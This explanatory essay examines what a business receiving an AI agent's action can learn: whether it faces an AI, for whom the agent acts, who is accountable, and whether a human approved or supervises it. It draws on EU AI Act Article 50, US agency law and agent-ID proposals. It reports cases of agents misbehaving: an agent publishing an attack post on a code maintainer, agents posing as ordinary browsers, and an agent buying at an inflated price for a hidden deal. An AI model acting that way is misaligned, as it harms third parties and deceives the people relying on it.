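# Disclosing How Much Human Oversight Stands Behind an Acting AI Agent

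## What another party may want to know about an acting AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, buying things or signing up for services. Most well-known agents launched, or gained the ability to act, in 2024 and 2025. Their actions affect people who never chose to use them, such as a shop owner who receives an order, a stranger who receives an email or the operator of a website that an agent visits. These people may learn that they are dealing with an AI, but they seldom learn whether a human approved the action, who will be responsible if it goes wrong, or what limits the agent works under.

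### A boiler order

A homeowner's boiler is failing. She asks her AI agent to find a replacement and sets a limit of 4,500 euros. The agent compares offers and emails a small heating firm to order a new boiler for 4,000 euros, including installation. The email contains her name and address, the boiler model, the price and a request for an installation date. The firm has to decide whether to buy the parts and reserve a fitter for two days.

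The homeowner is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The heating firm is the counterparty, anyone at whom an agent's action is directed. The provider is the company that develops the agent and offers it under its own name. EU law adds the deployer, anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for purely personal purposes. The homeowner is not a deployer because she is heating her own house, but a property company that used the same agent to order a boiler for a rented flat would be.

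Google places automated calls to businesses in the United States for people who use its search and maps, to book appointments or ask about prices and availability. In summer 2026 it extended the price calls to home services such as roofing. According to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026), the caller introduces itself as an automated system acting for a customer. From this introduction, a roofer knows that a machine is calling for a customer, but not whether that customer has a budget or has authorised anything beyond a question.

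### Six facts behind one email

The heating firm might want to know six things about the order. The table starts with a version of the order that has no problems, then changes one fact at a time.

| What the firm might want to know | Everything in order | Only this fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| That it faces an AI | An AI agent wrote and sent the email | Her nephew sends the same email by hand, under the same limit and with the same consent |
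| For whom the agent acts | The homeowner | The boiler is for her father's flat and the agent acts for him, though she has agreed to answer for the bill |
| Who answers for it | The homeowner | The provider has undertaken to answer for orders its agent places |
| What it may do | Spend up to 4,500 euros on a boiler | The limit is 3,500 euros, and her son taps "confirm" on her phone without knowing that |
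| Whether a person approved this order | She read the order and confirmed it | The agent orders within the limit and asks nobody |
| How closely anyone supervises the agent | She follows its messages and can stop it | She confirms the order and does not look again for a week |

The email could be word for word the same in all seven versions. Nothing in its text would help the firm tell them apart.

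Authority, approval and supervision are easy to confuse. Authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do, including limits on amount, subject and time. Approval is a person's consent to one particular action before it takes effect. Supervision is a person's ongoing monitoring of the agent, with the ability to correct or stop it. An order for 4,000 euros under a limit of 4,500 is within the agent's authority even if no person has seen it. The son's tap is an approval without authority, so a firm told that "a person approved this" still doesn't know whether the right person did. Supervision matters after the order is sent, when the agent may accept a different model, a later date or an extra charge for removing the old boiler.

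The accountable party is the person or organisation that must answer for what the agent does. It may be the principal, the deployer or the provider, and a name on an email is not enough to establish which.

A person can know that they are dealing with an AI agent without knowing who operates it or whether a human directed its actions. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a post attacking him. Shambaugh knew that the agent was an AI, but he wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody had come forward to claim it and that he could not establish whether a human had prompted the post. The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source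 developer*, he said that he gave the agent little day-to-day guidance and neither started the post nor read it before publication.

If that is true, nobody approved the post. The operator also supervised the agent very little. One of the operator's typical messages was "Respond how you want", and the agent ran for six more days after the post appeared. Whether the agent had permission to attack a named person is harder to judge. The operator had told it to find projects and submit code, and its file of standing instructions encouraged strong opinions and discouraged backing down. Shambaugh believes the operator's account but cannot check it, and the operator is still anonymous.

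Loosemore (2026), who has also worked on the receiving side, gives a similar list in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital. It tells organisations to look for evidence of who operates the agent, which individual agent it is, who is behind the request, what that person permitted and whether the request falls within that permission. Organisations should also be able to halt the agent, investigate what it did and correct any mistake. The list leaves out approval of the specific action because Loosemore would have the organisation ask the person directly, with a fresh "are you sure?", before anything unusual or irreversible. A bank or a council can build such a step, but a heating firm with four employees would have to phone the person, and the number in the email might lead back to the agent.

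### Who would learn it, and in what form

The heating firm needs short answers before it orders parts. An investigator, such as a court, an insurer, or a payment company looking into a disputed charge, arrives later and needs much more detail to reconstruct what happened: the instruction the homeowner gave, the limit in force that day, and the minute at which somebody tapped "confirm". The public, including regulators and people choosing a product, wants to know how a given agent generally behaves rather than what it did in this case.

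Information that helps one audience can be useless to another. Drawing on public documents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks its user for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, continues without asking once it has started. This helps a buyer choose between the two products, but the heating firm could use it only if it knew which product had sent the email. Even then, the firm would learn only how the product generally behaves, not what happened with this order.

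The form of the disclosure matters as much as the audience. The simplest form is a bare statement, such as a line at the foot of the email: "I am an AI agent acting for the customer named above." The agent can volunteer it or give it when asked. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues for building disclosure on request into AI models, so that a model admits to being an AI whenever someone asks directly, because a fraudster can leave a label out of the interface. Either way, the reader has to take the statement on trust, and people abuse that trust. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reported from data of the security firm Cequence that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent in one week of October 2026. All of them went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying out stolen passwords. This traffic was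 about one and a half times the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, also contained a great deal of human activity posing as AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

A proof that the website can check removes some of the need for trust. A digital signature is one such proof. The provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent's request carries a code computed from the request and the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check that the code matches the request. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid code. ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests this way. A valid signature establishes that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it does not establish any of the other five facts.

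Some proposals would therefore give each fact its own field. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) sketches a set of headers, which are lines of information sent with every web request. One names the agent and its version, another names the user it represents, and another carries a token linking the agent to that user's existing account. The paper's example lists the user as "anonymous", so a website could confirm that the agent has a subscriber's access without learning who the subscriber is. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and would require agents to identify their authorising principals to the platforms they visit. It argues that platforms otherwise cannot distinguish a paying reader's agent from a scraper copying articles without permission. It concedes that the requirement raises a difficulty when the reader could have visited anonymously in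 person.

Finally, someone may keep a record and release it on request. Such a record suits the investigator best, because it can include detail that the counterparty doesn't need. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, goes further and publishes a replay of its agents' actions for each day. On Christmas Day 2025 its agents, given the goal "Do random acts of kindness", sent unsolicited thank-you emails to strangers, including the programmer Rob Pike. Simon Willison, another programmer, used the replay to work out what had happened. Shambaugh had no such replay, and had to hope that someone would chart the hours when MJ Rathbun was active.

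### How little agents disclose now

The best count of current practice is the Index that Staufer and colleagues compiled, which describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The team used AI research tools to list 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. A product had to be able to pursue broad goals and change things in the world with little human involvement. It had to be significant, as shown by at least 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming. Twelve chat assistants, five browser agents and thirteen platforms for business workflows met all three sets.

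Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and a second person reviewed every entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts. Fewer than a quarter responded, and the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents. The business platforms mostly leave disclosure to their customers, so a firm that builds a sales agent on one must itself decide whether to tell people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the recipient of an email may not know that an AI is involved. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers this gap in part.

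Disclosure to websites is no better. Only seven agents have published stable identifiers, meaning a fixed name that the software gives when it requests a page and the range of internet addresses it uses. Anyone can copy the name, but a website can detect a copy if the request comes from an address outside the published range. Six agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, though the University of Cambridge's press statement on the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the number as "at least six".

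The finding of "no documented disclosure" rests mainly on manuals, policies and help pages. The annotators sometimes tried a product's interface, but they ran no experiments, and their guide rules out testing how agents identify themselves to websites. They wrote "None" where they had confirmed that something was absent and "None found" where they had found no public information. An agent among the 21 may well still introduce itself as an AI in every email it sends. An entry that does report something can also be weak evidence. The entry on how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, identifies itself to humans contains only a remark about watermarks and a rule against using Claude to pass as a person. From these, the annotators infer that those who run Claude Code must not hide what it is. But a rule for users doesn't show that the agent tells the recipient of an email that it is an AI.

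The count is also nearly a year old. In early December 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition, and no newer count of the same kind seems to exist. The market has changed since. In November, Southern (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that Meta's agent Muse, which is not among the 30, now sends most of the agent requests the firm observes.

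Newer work includes observations of how AI systems behave, which the Index left out, but it covers narrower groups of systems. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found several AI systems collecting web pages under the names of ordinary browsers. These were scrapers, which gather text but don't make purchases. Pogorelec reports that Cequence's data also include an agent that acts for customers. It appeared on a telecom carrier's sites in September 2026, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. It signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

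Websites can sometimes infer that a visitor is an AI agent even when nobody has told them. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site and recorded how six agents, several conventional crawlers and human visitors connected to it, moved the mouse and typed. A simple classifier then assigned every visitor to the right type. But the test covered one site under controlled conditions, and accuracy was much lower after only three requests. The telecom carrier needed luck. When a new browser version came out, its customers took about two weeks to adopt it, while almost all of the suspicious traffic switched within 48 hours. Such inference can show only whether a visitor is an AI, and perhaps which one. The heating firm can't use this method because it has only a single email and no traffic to compare.

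## That it is an AI: what EU law requires an agent to say

The heating firm cannot tell from a single email whether an AI agent wrote it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has made the agent's provider responsible for ensuring that the firm is told. This is the first of the six facts the firm might want to know. The European Commission reads the Article as also covering a second, the identity of the principal, but it is doubtful that the text supports that reading.

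### What Article 50(1) requires

Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page exempts providers where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, or where the law authorises the system for detecting or prosecuting crime.

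The European Commission published the most detailed interpretation, its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

Only the provider has this duty. The homeowner has no duty under Article 50(1), and neither would a property company that used the same agent, because Article 50 gives deployers duties only for other matters, such as deep fakes. The homeowner would not break the rule by telling her agent to leave out the label. Compliance would depend on whether the provider had designed the agent well enough to keep the label in. The duty also covers providers outside the EU whose agents write to people in the EU, though incidental or unforeseeable contact is not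 enough on its own. Providers that release an agent as open-source software still have the duty.

A company can become a provider without training its own model. The European Commission counts a firm as a provider if it develops an AI system in-house, or modifies another company's system, and puts it into service under its own name. This matters for the business platforms in the AI Agent Index, most of which leave disclosure to their customers. A customer that uses a platform's ready-made agent can look to the platform company for the disclosure, but one that builds its own sales agent on the platform may well be the provider and have to ensure disclosure itself.

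The duty applies only if four conditions all hold. The system must be an AI system, which excludes a conventional out-of-office reply. It must be intended to interact, meaning that it can take input from a person and respond to it. The interaction must be direct, with no human passing on the AI's output to the person. And there must be a natural person on the other side. The boiler agent meets the first three conditions, since it writes the email, sends it and can handle the firm's answer. It makes no difference that the agent wrote first, or that the exchange may end after one reply.

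Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly and distinguishably, at the latest when they first interact with the system. In the European Commission's view, this applies to each new person. If the office manager takes the order and a fitter later writes to the agent about access to the cellar, the fitter must also be told that it is an AI. For email, the Commission gives the example of an AI label at the top of the message. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a mark that only software can read. ChatGPT Agent's signed web requests would therefore not be enough on their own, because a person who reads the resulting order never sees the signature.

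One notice that the agent is an AI is usually enough, but the provider must also make the agent disclose this whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. The European Commission's draft of May 2026 only encouraged this. The final wording is close to what *Disclosure By Design* proposed, except that the duty falls on the provider of the finished system. The Commission only encourages other companies that supply the underlying models to build in such disclosure.

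The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It applies when it would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI, a standard the Commission interprets in line with EU consumer law. The Commission would limit the exception to cases where such a person has almost no doubt, and it does not accept general awareness of chatbots as proof that people recognise one when they meet it. A provider can rely on the exception for a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, but hardly for the boiler order. A heating engineer's expertise is in boilers rather than software, and the email reads like any other customer's.

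A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible mainly where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including the heating firm, may complain. Agents that were already on the market in August got no grace period for this duty. Providers of the agents for which the Index found no documented disclosure practice risk a fine if those agents now send unlabelled emails to people in the EU.

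### What the Commission adds for agents

The AI Act does not use the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out in a commentary on the May draft. The Commission considered bringing agents into the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended it, but decided against it and covered them in the guidelines instead, mainly in paragraph 31.

That paragraph covers agents that can interact with the people who instruct them, or with anyone else, during a task. The European Commission's examples include managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and making purchases. Such agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. The Commission justifies this by the need for transparency about how authority is delegated and who is accountable for what the agent does.

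A provider often cannot know in advance whom its agent will interact with. It should then build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself as an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including one acting for a company. An agent that sends email will almost always meet this condition, since the provider cannot know who reads the heating firm's inbox.

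Building disclosure into an agent's architecture is more reliable than instructing the model to disclose, because an instruction is text in the model's input and the model may fail to follow it. For example, a mail tool can add a label to every outgoing message whatever the model does. The Commission does not prescribe such a tool, but a provider that relied on an instruction alone would fall short of paragraph 31.

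The May draft's paragraph on agents called only for providers to instruct an agent to disclose that it is an AI where it was likely to interact with a person. It did not mention the principal or architecture. The final version also added two limits in the paragraph before the one on agents. A message that a human has properly reviewed and sent needs no label, and the rule does not cover exchanges between AI systems that are not meant to reach a person.

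The guidelines also say that an agent should disclose itself again at "key steps", such as authorisation, reporting and validation. It owes this repeated disclosure only to the person who instructs it. When a message on the homeowner's phone asks her to confirm the order, she should be able to see that it comes from an AI, but the agent need not repeat the disclosure to the heating firm. The law firm Gleiss Lutz specifies the recipient in its account of the rule. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* omits the recipient and says that the agent should disclose on whose behalf it acts and "reaffirm this at key steps". A seller who read only that summary might expect the agent to tell it when somebody authorises an order. That would be close to a disclosure of approval, which the guidelines do not require.

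### Does the Article require the principal's name?

The fines are for breaches of Article 50, so it matters whether the Article contains the duty to name the principal. The wording suggests that it does not. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, and Article 50(5) regulates only when and how they receive that information. Where the legislators wanted a responsible person, they included the requirement explicitly, as in Article 50(4), where the exception for AI-generated texts that have passed editorial review applies only if somebody holds editorial responsibility. Article 50(1) has no similar requirement.

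The Commission's other descriptions of the duty fit the narrow reading. Its paragraph on the substance of the notification mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. Its question-and-answer page lists AI agents among the systems Article 50 covers but does not mention principals. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), an explanation of the final guidelines by the Slovenian agency AKOS, also mentions agents but not principals. These are summaries, so an omission proves little, but if a second item of information were mandatory, at least one of them would probably mention it.

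The Commission's best argument is the purpose of Article 50, which it says should reduce risks including impersonation, deception and fraud. The recital behind Article 50(1) is about letting people make informed decisions and adjust their trust. Someone who opens a chatbot on a company's website can usually see whose chatbot it is, but someone who gets an email from an agent may not know whose agent it is, even if the email says "I am an AI". The heating firm can hardly judge how far to trust an order if it knows only that a machine placed it.

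EU courts interpret legislation in light of its purpose, but the purpose is a weak basis for a fine of 15 million euros here because it would justify so many other duties. It would equally support a duty to disclose the spending limit, or whether the homeowner approved the order, and the Commission finds neither duty in Article 50(1).

Lawyers who advise companies are cautious about this. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* (2026) observes that a reader of Article 50 alone would not easily see how far these expectations go, since much of the detail is only in the guidelines. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls the Commission's reading "decisively agentic" and expects the guidelines to shape supervision from the start, whether or not they are binding. A careful provider will therefore have its agent name the principal, though one that does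 not would have a respectable defence, at least until the Court rules on the question.

Even on the Commission's reading, it is unclear what form the disclosure must take. Paragraph 31 does not settle whether the agent must give a full name or can use a phrase like "a customer", as Google's automated caller does in the United States.

### The boiler order under the rule

Article 50(1) applies whatever the size or legal form of the heating firm. It plainly protects a sole trader, who is a natural person. It also applies if the firm is a limited company with forty employees, because the employee who opens the email is a natural person too.

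The firm may instead have its own ordering agent, which reads incoming orders, checks stock and reserves a fitter. The European Commission excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, from the disclosure requirement where the output is not meant to reach a natural person. If the two agents exchange data through a technical interface and nobody reads it, the homeowner's agent need not identify itself. The firm could then buy the parts without anyone there learning that an AI ordered them.

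The exclusion helps much less with email. The homeowner's agent cannot tell whether a person or software reads the firm's inbox, and a person is reasonably likely to read it, so the label has to stay. Paragraph 31 also keeps an agent within the rule if it works through other agents that deal directly with people. If the ordering agent passes the order on to a fitter, word for word or as a line in his calendar, it is unclear whether the exchange between the two agents was ever purely "backend", and the guidelines offer no test for this.

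The clause on key steps helps the firm a little. Because the firm instructs the ordering agent, the agent should disclose to the firm's staff that it is an AI, including when it relies on another AI system's output. But this duty covers the agent's own nature, and it is unclear whether the agent must also say that the order came from an AI. It could do so only if it had that information.

Now suppose the agent only drafts the email. The homeowner reads the draft, corrects the boiler model, sends the message from her own account and answers the firm's reply herself. No label is necessary, because the Commission exempts outputs that are "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". Gleiss Lutz reads this exemption as depending on whether a person actually reviewed that particular output and sent it as the main contact, so it would not be enough that she could have stepped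 in.

Many uses of an agent will fall between these cases. The homeowner reads the order in an app and taps "confirm", and the agent sends it and handles the reply. She has reviewed the text, but the agent is corresponding with the firm, so the label is probably still necessary. If she had sent the same order from her own mail program, the firm would see no label, even though she had read and approved the order in both cases. In a longer exchange, the label could appear on some messages and not others, because the duty applies only to messages that no human has reviewed and sent.

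Under the rule, a person's approval affects only whether the label can be left off. The firm never learns of the approval. When an email arrives without a label, the firm cannot tell whether the homeowner wrote it herself, whether she sent a draft she had checked, or whether an agent sent it in breach of the rule.

### What the firm still does not know

The table compares the text of the Article and the Commission's guidelines with the six facts from the boiler order.

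| What the firm might want to know | Text of Article 50(1) and (5) | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| That it faces an AI | The provider must ensure that people know | Detailed advice on wording, place and timing |
| For whom the agent acts | Nothing | The agent must disclose it |
| Who answers for it | Nothing | A reason for naming the principal, but no separate disclosure |
| What it may do | Nothing | Digital credentials could show it, but are optional |
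| Whether a person approved this order | Nothing | No label if a person properly reviewed and sent the message |
| How closely anyone supervises the agent | Nothing | Nothing for the counterparty |

An agent that followed the guidelines exactly might begin its email with "This message comes from an AI agent acting for" and the homeowner's name. That line would be just as true if her limit were 3,500 euros and the order exceeded it, if nobody had seen the order, or if she had not looked at the agent's messages for a week. The Commission comes closest to addressing limits in a footnote on EU digital identity wallets, which could store proof of an agent's authorisations. Other laws, including data protection law, may require more, and Article 50 does not change those duties.

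Scott Shambaugh already knew that an AI had written the post attacking him, so a label would have added nothing. A duty to name the principal would have helped him a great deal, but he still would not have learned from it whether a human had prompted the post.

### Bot laws outside the EU

Most comparable laws elsewhere assume that a business runs the bot and a consumer talks to it, but in the boiler order a consumer's bot talks to a business.

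California's bot law of 2018 is an exception, because it applies to anyone who uses a bot and so could in principle cover the homeowner. In other ways its central provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower than Article 50(1). It forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the user also aims to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Disclosing the bot protects the user from liability, but a user without that intent need not disclose anything. A homeowner who really wants a boiler at the price in her email is not deceiving anybody about what the email says.

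The definition of a bot is a further obstacle. Counsel Stack's *California § 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". If the agent writes from the homeowner's email account, among hundreds of messages she typed herself, that account hardly fits the definition. If she confirms every order, the orders are also arguably the result of a person. Here too, whether the law applies depends on how much the person does, which the counterparty is not told. A bill to amend these sections passed the State Assembly by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025 and stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

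California's newer law on customer service chatbots, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, applies to businesses with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids them to present such a chatbot as human and requires them to disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. If a customer asks for a human, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to arrange an appointment. Article 50 gives nobody a right to reach a person. The Californian law protects only customers, however, so it does not help a heating firm that receives an order from a customer's agent. It also exempts channels that businesses use solely with each other.

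Maine has a similar law, in force since 24 September 2025. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes it as requiring businesses to notify consumers that they are not dealing with a live human, where a reasonable consumer could not tell. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* notes that the law does not specify when in the conversation the notice must come.

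South Korea requires operators of generative AI to tell users in advance that a product relies on it, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. Under the Act, users are those who receive the AI product or service, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. In the boiler case the user is the homeowner, who already knows that she has an AI agent. The Act also requires a label on what generative AI produces, and this label might reach the heating firm with the email. The firm would then know that AI generated the text, but not who was behind the order.

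## For whom it acts and who answers for it

If the agent's email names the homeowner, the heating firm knows who the agent acts for. It may still not know who will answer for the order if something goes wrong, or who a court would make pay. These are usually the same person, but they can be three different people.

Suppose the boiler is for a flat owned by the homeowner's father. The agent acts for him within a limit of 3,500 euros, so he is the principal. The homeowner set the agent up, keeps its records and has told the firm she will deal with any complaints, so she is the accountable party. Her adult son, who does not know about the limit, has the agent order a boiler for 4,000 euros and signs the email "on behalf of my grandfather". The grandfather refuses to pay. Under the American rules explained below, the firm's best claim would be against the son, because he claimed a permission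 his grandfather never gave. The homeowner has to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again, but she never promised to pay for a boiler.

A line such as "the homeowner is responsible for this agent" is therefore ambiguous. The firm might read it as a promise of payment when it only names the person to complain to.

### How the law treats a human representative

Agency law sets out who owes what when people buy and sell through representatives. The standard American statement of it is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement summarizes case law and is not a statute, but American courts often follow it. A European court hearing the boiler case would apply its own national law and might decide differently. The Restatement is still the best place to start, because much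 of the legal writing on AI agents builds on it.

If the homeowner authorizes a friend to order the boiler for her, what the firm knows when it accepts the order determines who owes it the price.

If the friend says he is ordering for the homeowner and gives her name, she is a disclosed principal (section 6.01). The contract is between her and the firm, and the friend is not a party to it unless he and the firm agree otherwise.

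If the friend says only that he is ordering for "a customer", she is an unidentified principal (section 6.02). She is a party to the contract, and so is the friend unless he and the firm agree otherwise. The firm cannot check the credit or reputation of somebody it cannot name, so the law presumes that it is also relying on the friend.

If the friend orders as though the boiler were for himself, the homeowner is an undisclosed principal (section 6.03). The friend is a party to the contract because the firm believed it was dealing with him. The homeowner is normally a party too, so the firm can also claim against her if it finds out about her.

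Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain these rules as a way to get information to the person who needs it. The representative knows who the principal is and can escape liability by naming him. The rules also let the representative conceal the principal for as long as he likes, provided that he accepts liability for the contract himself.

All this assumes that the friend had authority, which can be broader than his instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although two others charge $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the boss stressed the urgency and did not mention the price. A representative has implied authority to do what he reasonably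 understands the task to require, so the homeowner's friend could probably agree to a modest charge for taking the old boiler away.

A principal may also have to honour a deal she never permitted. Apparent authority (section 2.03) exists when the other side reasonably believes that the representative has permission, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Riedl and Desai give the example of an employee with the title "VP of Operations", a matching email signature and a purchase order in his name. A seller can rely on these even if the company has privately told the employee not to sign. The representative's own assurance is not enough. If the homeowner had written to the firm that her friend was handling the boiler, a private limit of 3,500 euros would probably not save her from paying 4,000. The limit would probably protect her if the firm had only the friend's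 word that he could act for her.

In that case the firm can turn to the friend. Anyone who makes a contract for somebody else implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so (section 6.10). If he lacks it, he owes the other side damages, including the profit it would have made on the deal. An honest mistake is no defence, which is why the grandson in the first example is liable. The representative is not liable if he says that he is not making this promise, if the other side knows that he lacks authority, or if the principal later accepts the deal. A seller who deals with a human representative therefore doesn't need to check his authority, because the representative has to pay if the principal does not.

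### What changes when the representative is software

A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement says that a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot legally be a principal or an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the apparent consensus but notes that Chopra and White, and also Scholz, have suggested that the law could regard AI agents as "constructive agents". Bayern replies that agency law would only complicate matters when an algorithm does something unexpected. The article suggests a compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

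If the agent is an instrument, the boiler order is the homeowner's order, as if she had sent it by fax. This works well when everyone knows whose instrument it is. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger he could have a discount the airline did not offer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence, as Desai and Riedl recount. The passenger could easily tell whom to bring the claim against, because the chatbot was on the airline's own site.

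The heating firm has only an email. The table compares what the firm can claim under the American rules when a human orders the boiler and when software does, assuming that software is an instrument.

| What the firm knows, or what goes wrong | A human placed the order | Software placed the order |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the customer's name | The customer owes the price | The customer owes the price |
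| It knows that there is a customer, but not who | The customer and the representative both owe it | The customer owes it, but the firm cannot name her |
| It believes that the sender is the buyer | The customer and the representative both owe it | The customer owes it, but the firm does not know that she exists |
| The order exceeded the customer's permission | The customer owes the price if she made the representative look authorised; otherwise the representative owes damages | Perhaps the customer, perhaps nobody |

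In the middle two rows, a firm that does not know who the customer is can hold the human representative liable, but it loses that protection when the representative is software. A roofer is in this position when Google's automated caller says that it is calling for a customer. A human who said the same and then ordered a roof would be liable for the price, but software cannot be. Google is liable only if it has agreed to answer for the order or some other law makes it liable, and not merely because its software placed the call.

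The last row is uncertain because courts could reason in two ways that lead to opposite results. If the agent spends 4,000 euros against a limit of 3,500, a court that treats it as an instrument may hold the homeowner to the order, since people generally bear the consequences when their own tools malfunction. A court that applies the rules on authority may find that she is not bound, because she never permitted the purchase and never told the firm that she had. A human representative would then owe the firm damages under section 6.10, but no such person exists here, so the firm would bear the loss. Applying agency law's limits on authority without its implied promise would leave counterparties worse off than applying all of agency law or none of it.

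Liability also makes representatives careful. A human who exceeds his authority may have to pay for the deal himself, lose his pay or, in bad cases, face punitive damages or prosecution. Software has nothing to lose, so Desai and Riedl do not want courts to treat AI agents as if they were human ones. They use agency law to identify harms and look to engineering to prevent them. They think software could be better than people at passing on required information, since a developer can build an agent to do this and leave it little room to disobey. But the developer has to choose to build it that way, and the threat of being sued, which pushes a human representative to name his principal, does not influence an AI agent.

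### An argument for naming the principal

Riedl and Desai say AI developers should make agents tell third parties whom they are acting for. Computer scientists usually model an agent and the person who sets its goal, but leave out the third party, whom agency law has always included. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but "honest" has so far meant honest towards the user. Riedl and Desai would extend it to cover telling the third party truthfully that the agent is an AI and who its principal is.

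They do not think every transaction needs such a statement. Most online shops take orders through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to send another the data it requires. An order through an API usually carries payment details, so a bank or card company has already vouched for the money. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the customer can often get the payment reversed. This gives the seller most of what it would want from knowing the principal.

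The protection fails where an agent can make promises before it reaches payment. Riedl and Desai's example is a restaurant reservation bot that books tables and resells them for a fee. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has lost the table and does not know whom to bill. It might pursue the bot's developer if it can identify them. The restaurant might gladly take a booking from an agent that represents a regular guest, but without disclosure it cannot tell the two agents apart.

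The boiler order is more like the restaurant booking than the online purchase. The order arrives by email, the firm relies on it to buy parts and reserve a fitter, and the customer pays when the work is done. Businesses that work this way have the most to gain from learning who the principal is.

Agency law supports Riedl and Desai's conclusion less fully than they suggest, because it lets a human representative accept liability instead of naming the principal. Applied to AI agents, this rule would let a provider keep the customer anonymous if it guaranteed the order. For the heating firm, a guarantee from a large company might be worth more than a stranger's name. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 call for the agent to disclose for whom it acts, without offering this alternative. Riedl and Desai also warn that a court may hold developers liable for agents that conceal their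 principals, but they cite no decision that has done so.

An agent may also act for more than one party. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than 500 dollars. The agent finds it at 425 and at 450 dollars and buys it at 450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase within her limit and never learns of the cheaper offer. A human buyer who did this would breach his duty of loyalty. An email that named only the user as principal would be accurate about the contract, but a competing seller who lost the order would have good reason to want to know about the deal.

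### Identifying one agent among millions

Since the software cannot pay, the firm needs a reliable way to trace the software to a person. Agent IDs are meant to provide this. An agent ID identifies one agent and is linked to information about it and to someone who answers for it.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare such an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history. They would attach IDs to instances, each of which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. The homeowner's boiler order would be one instance, and booking a dentist's appointment in a separate session would be another. A product name is too coarse because two instances of the same product can behave differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has taken over one of them. A user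 account is also too coarse because it covers everything that a user's agents do.

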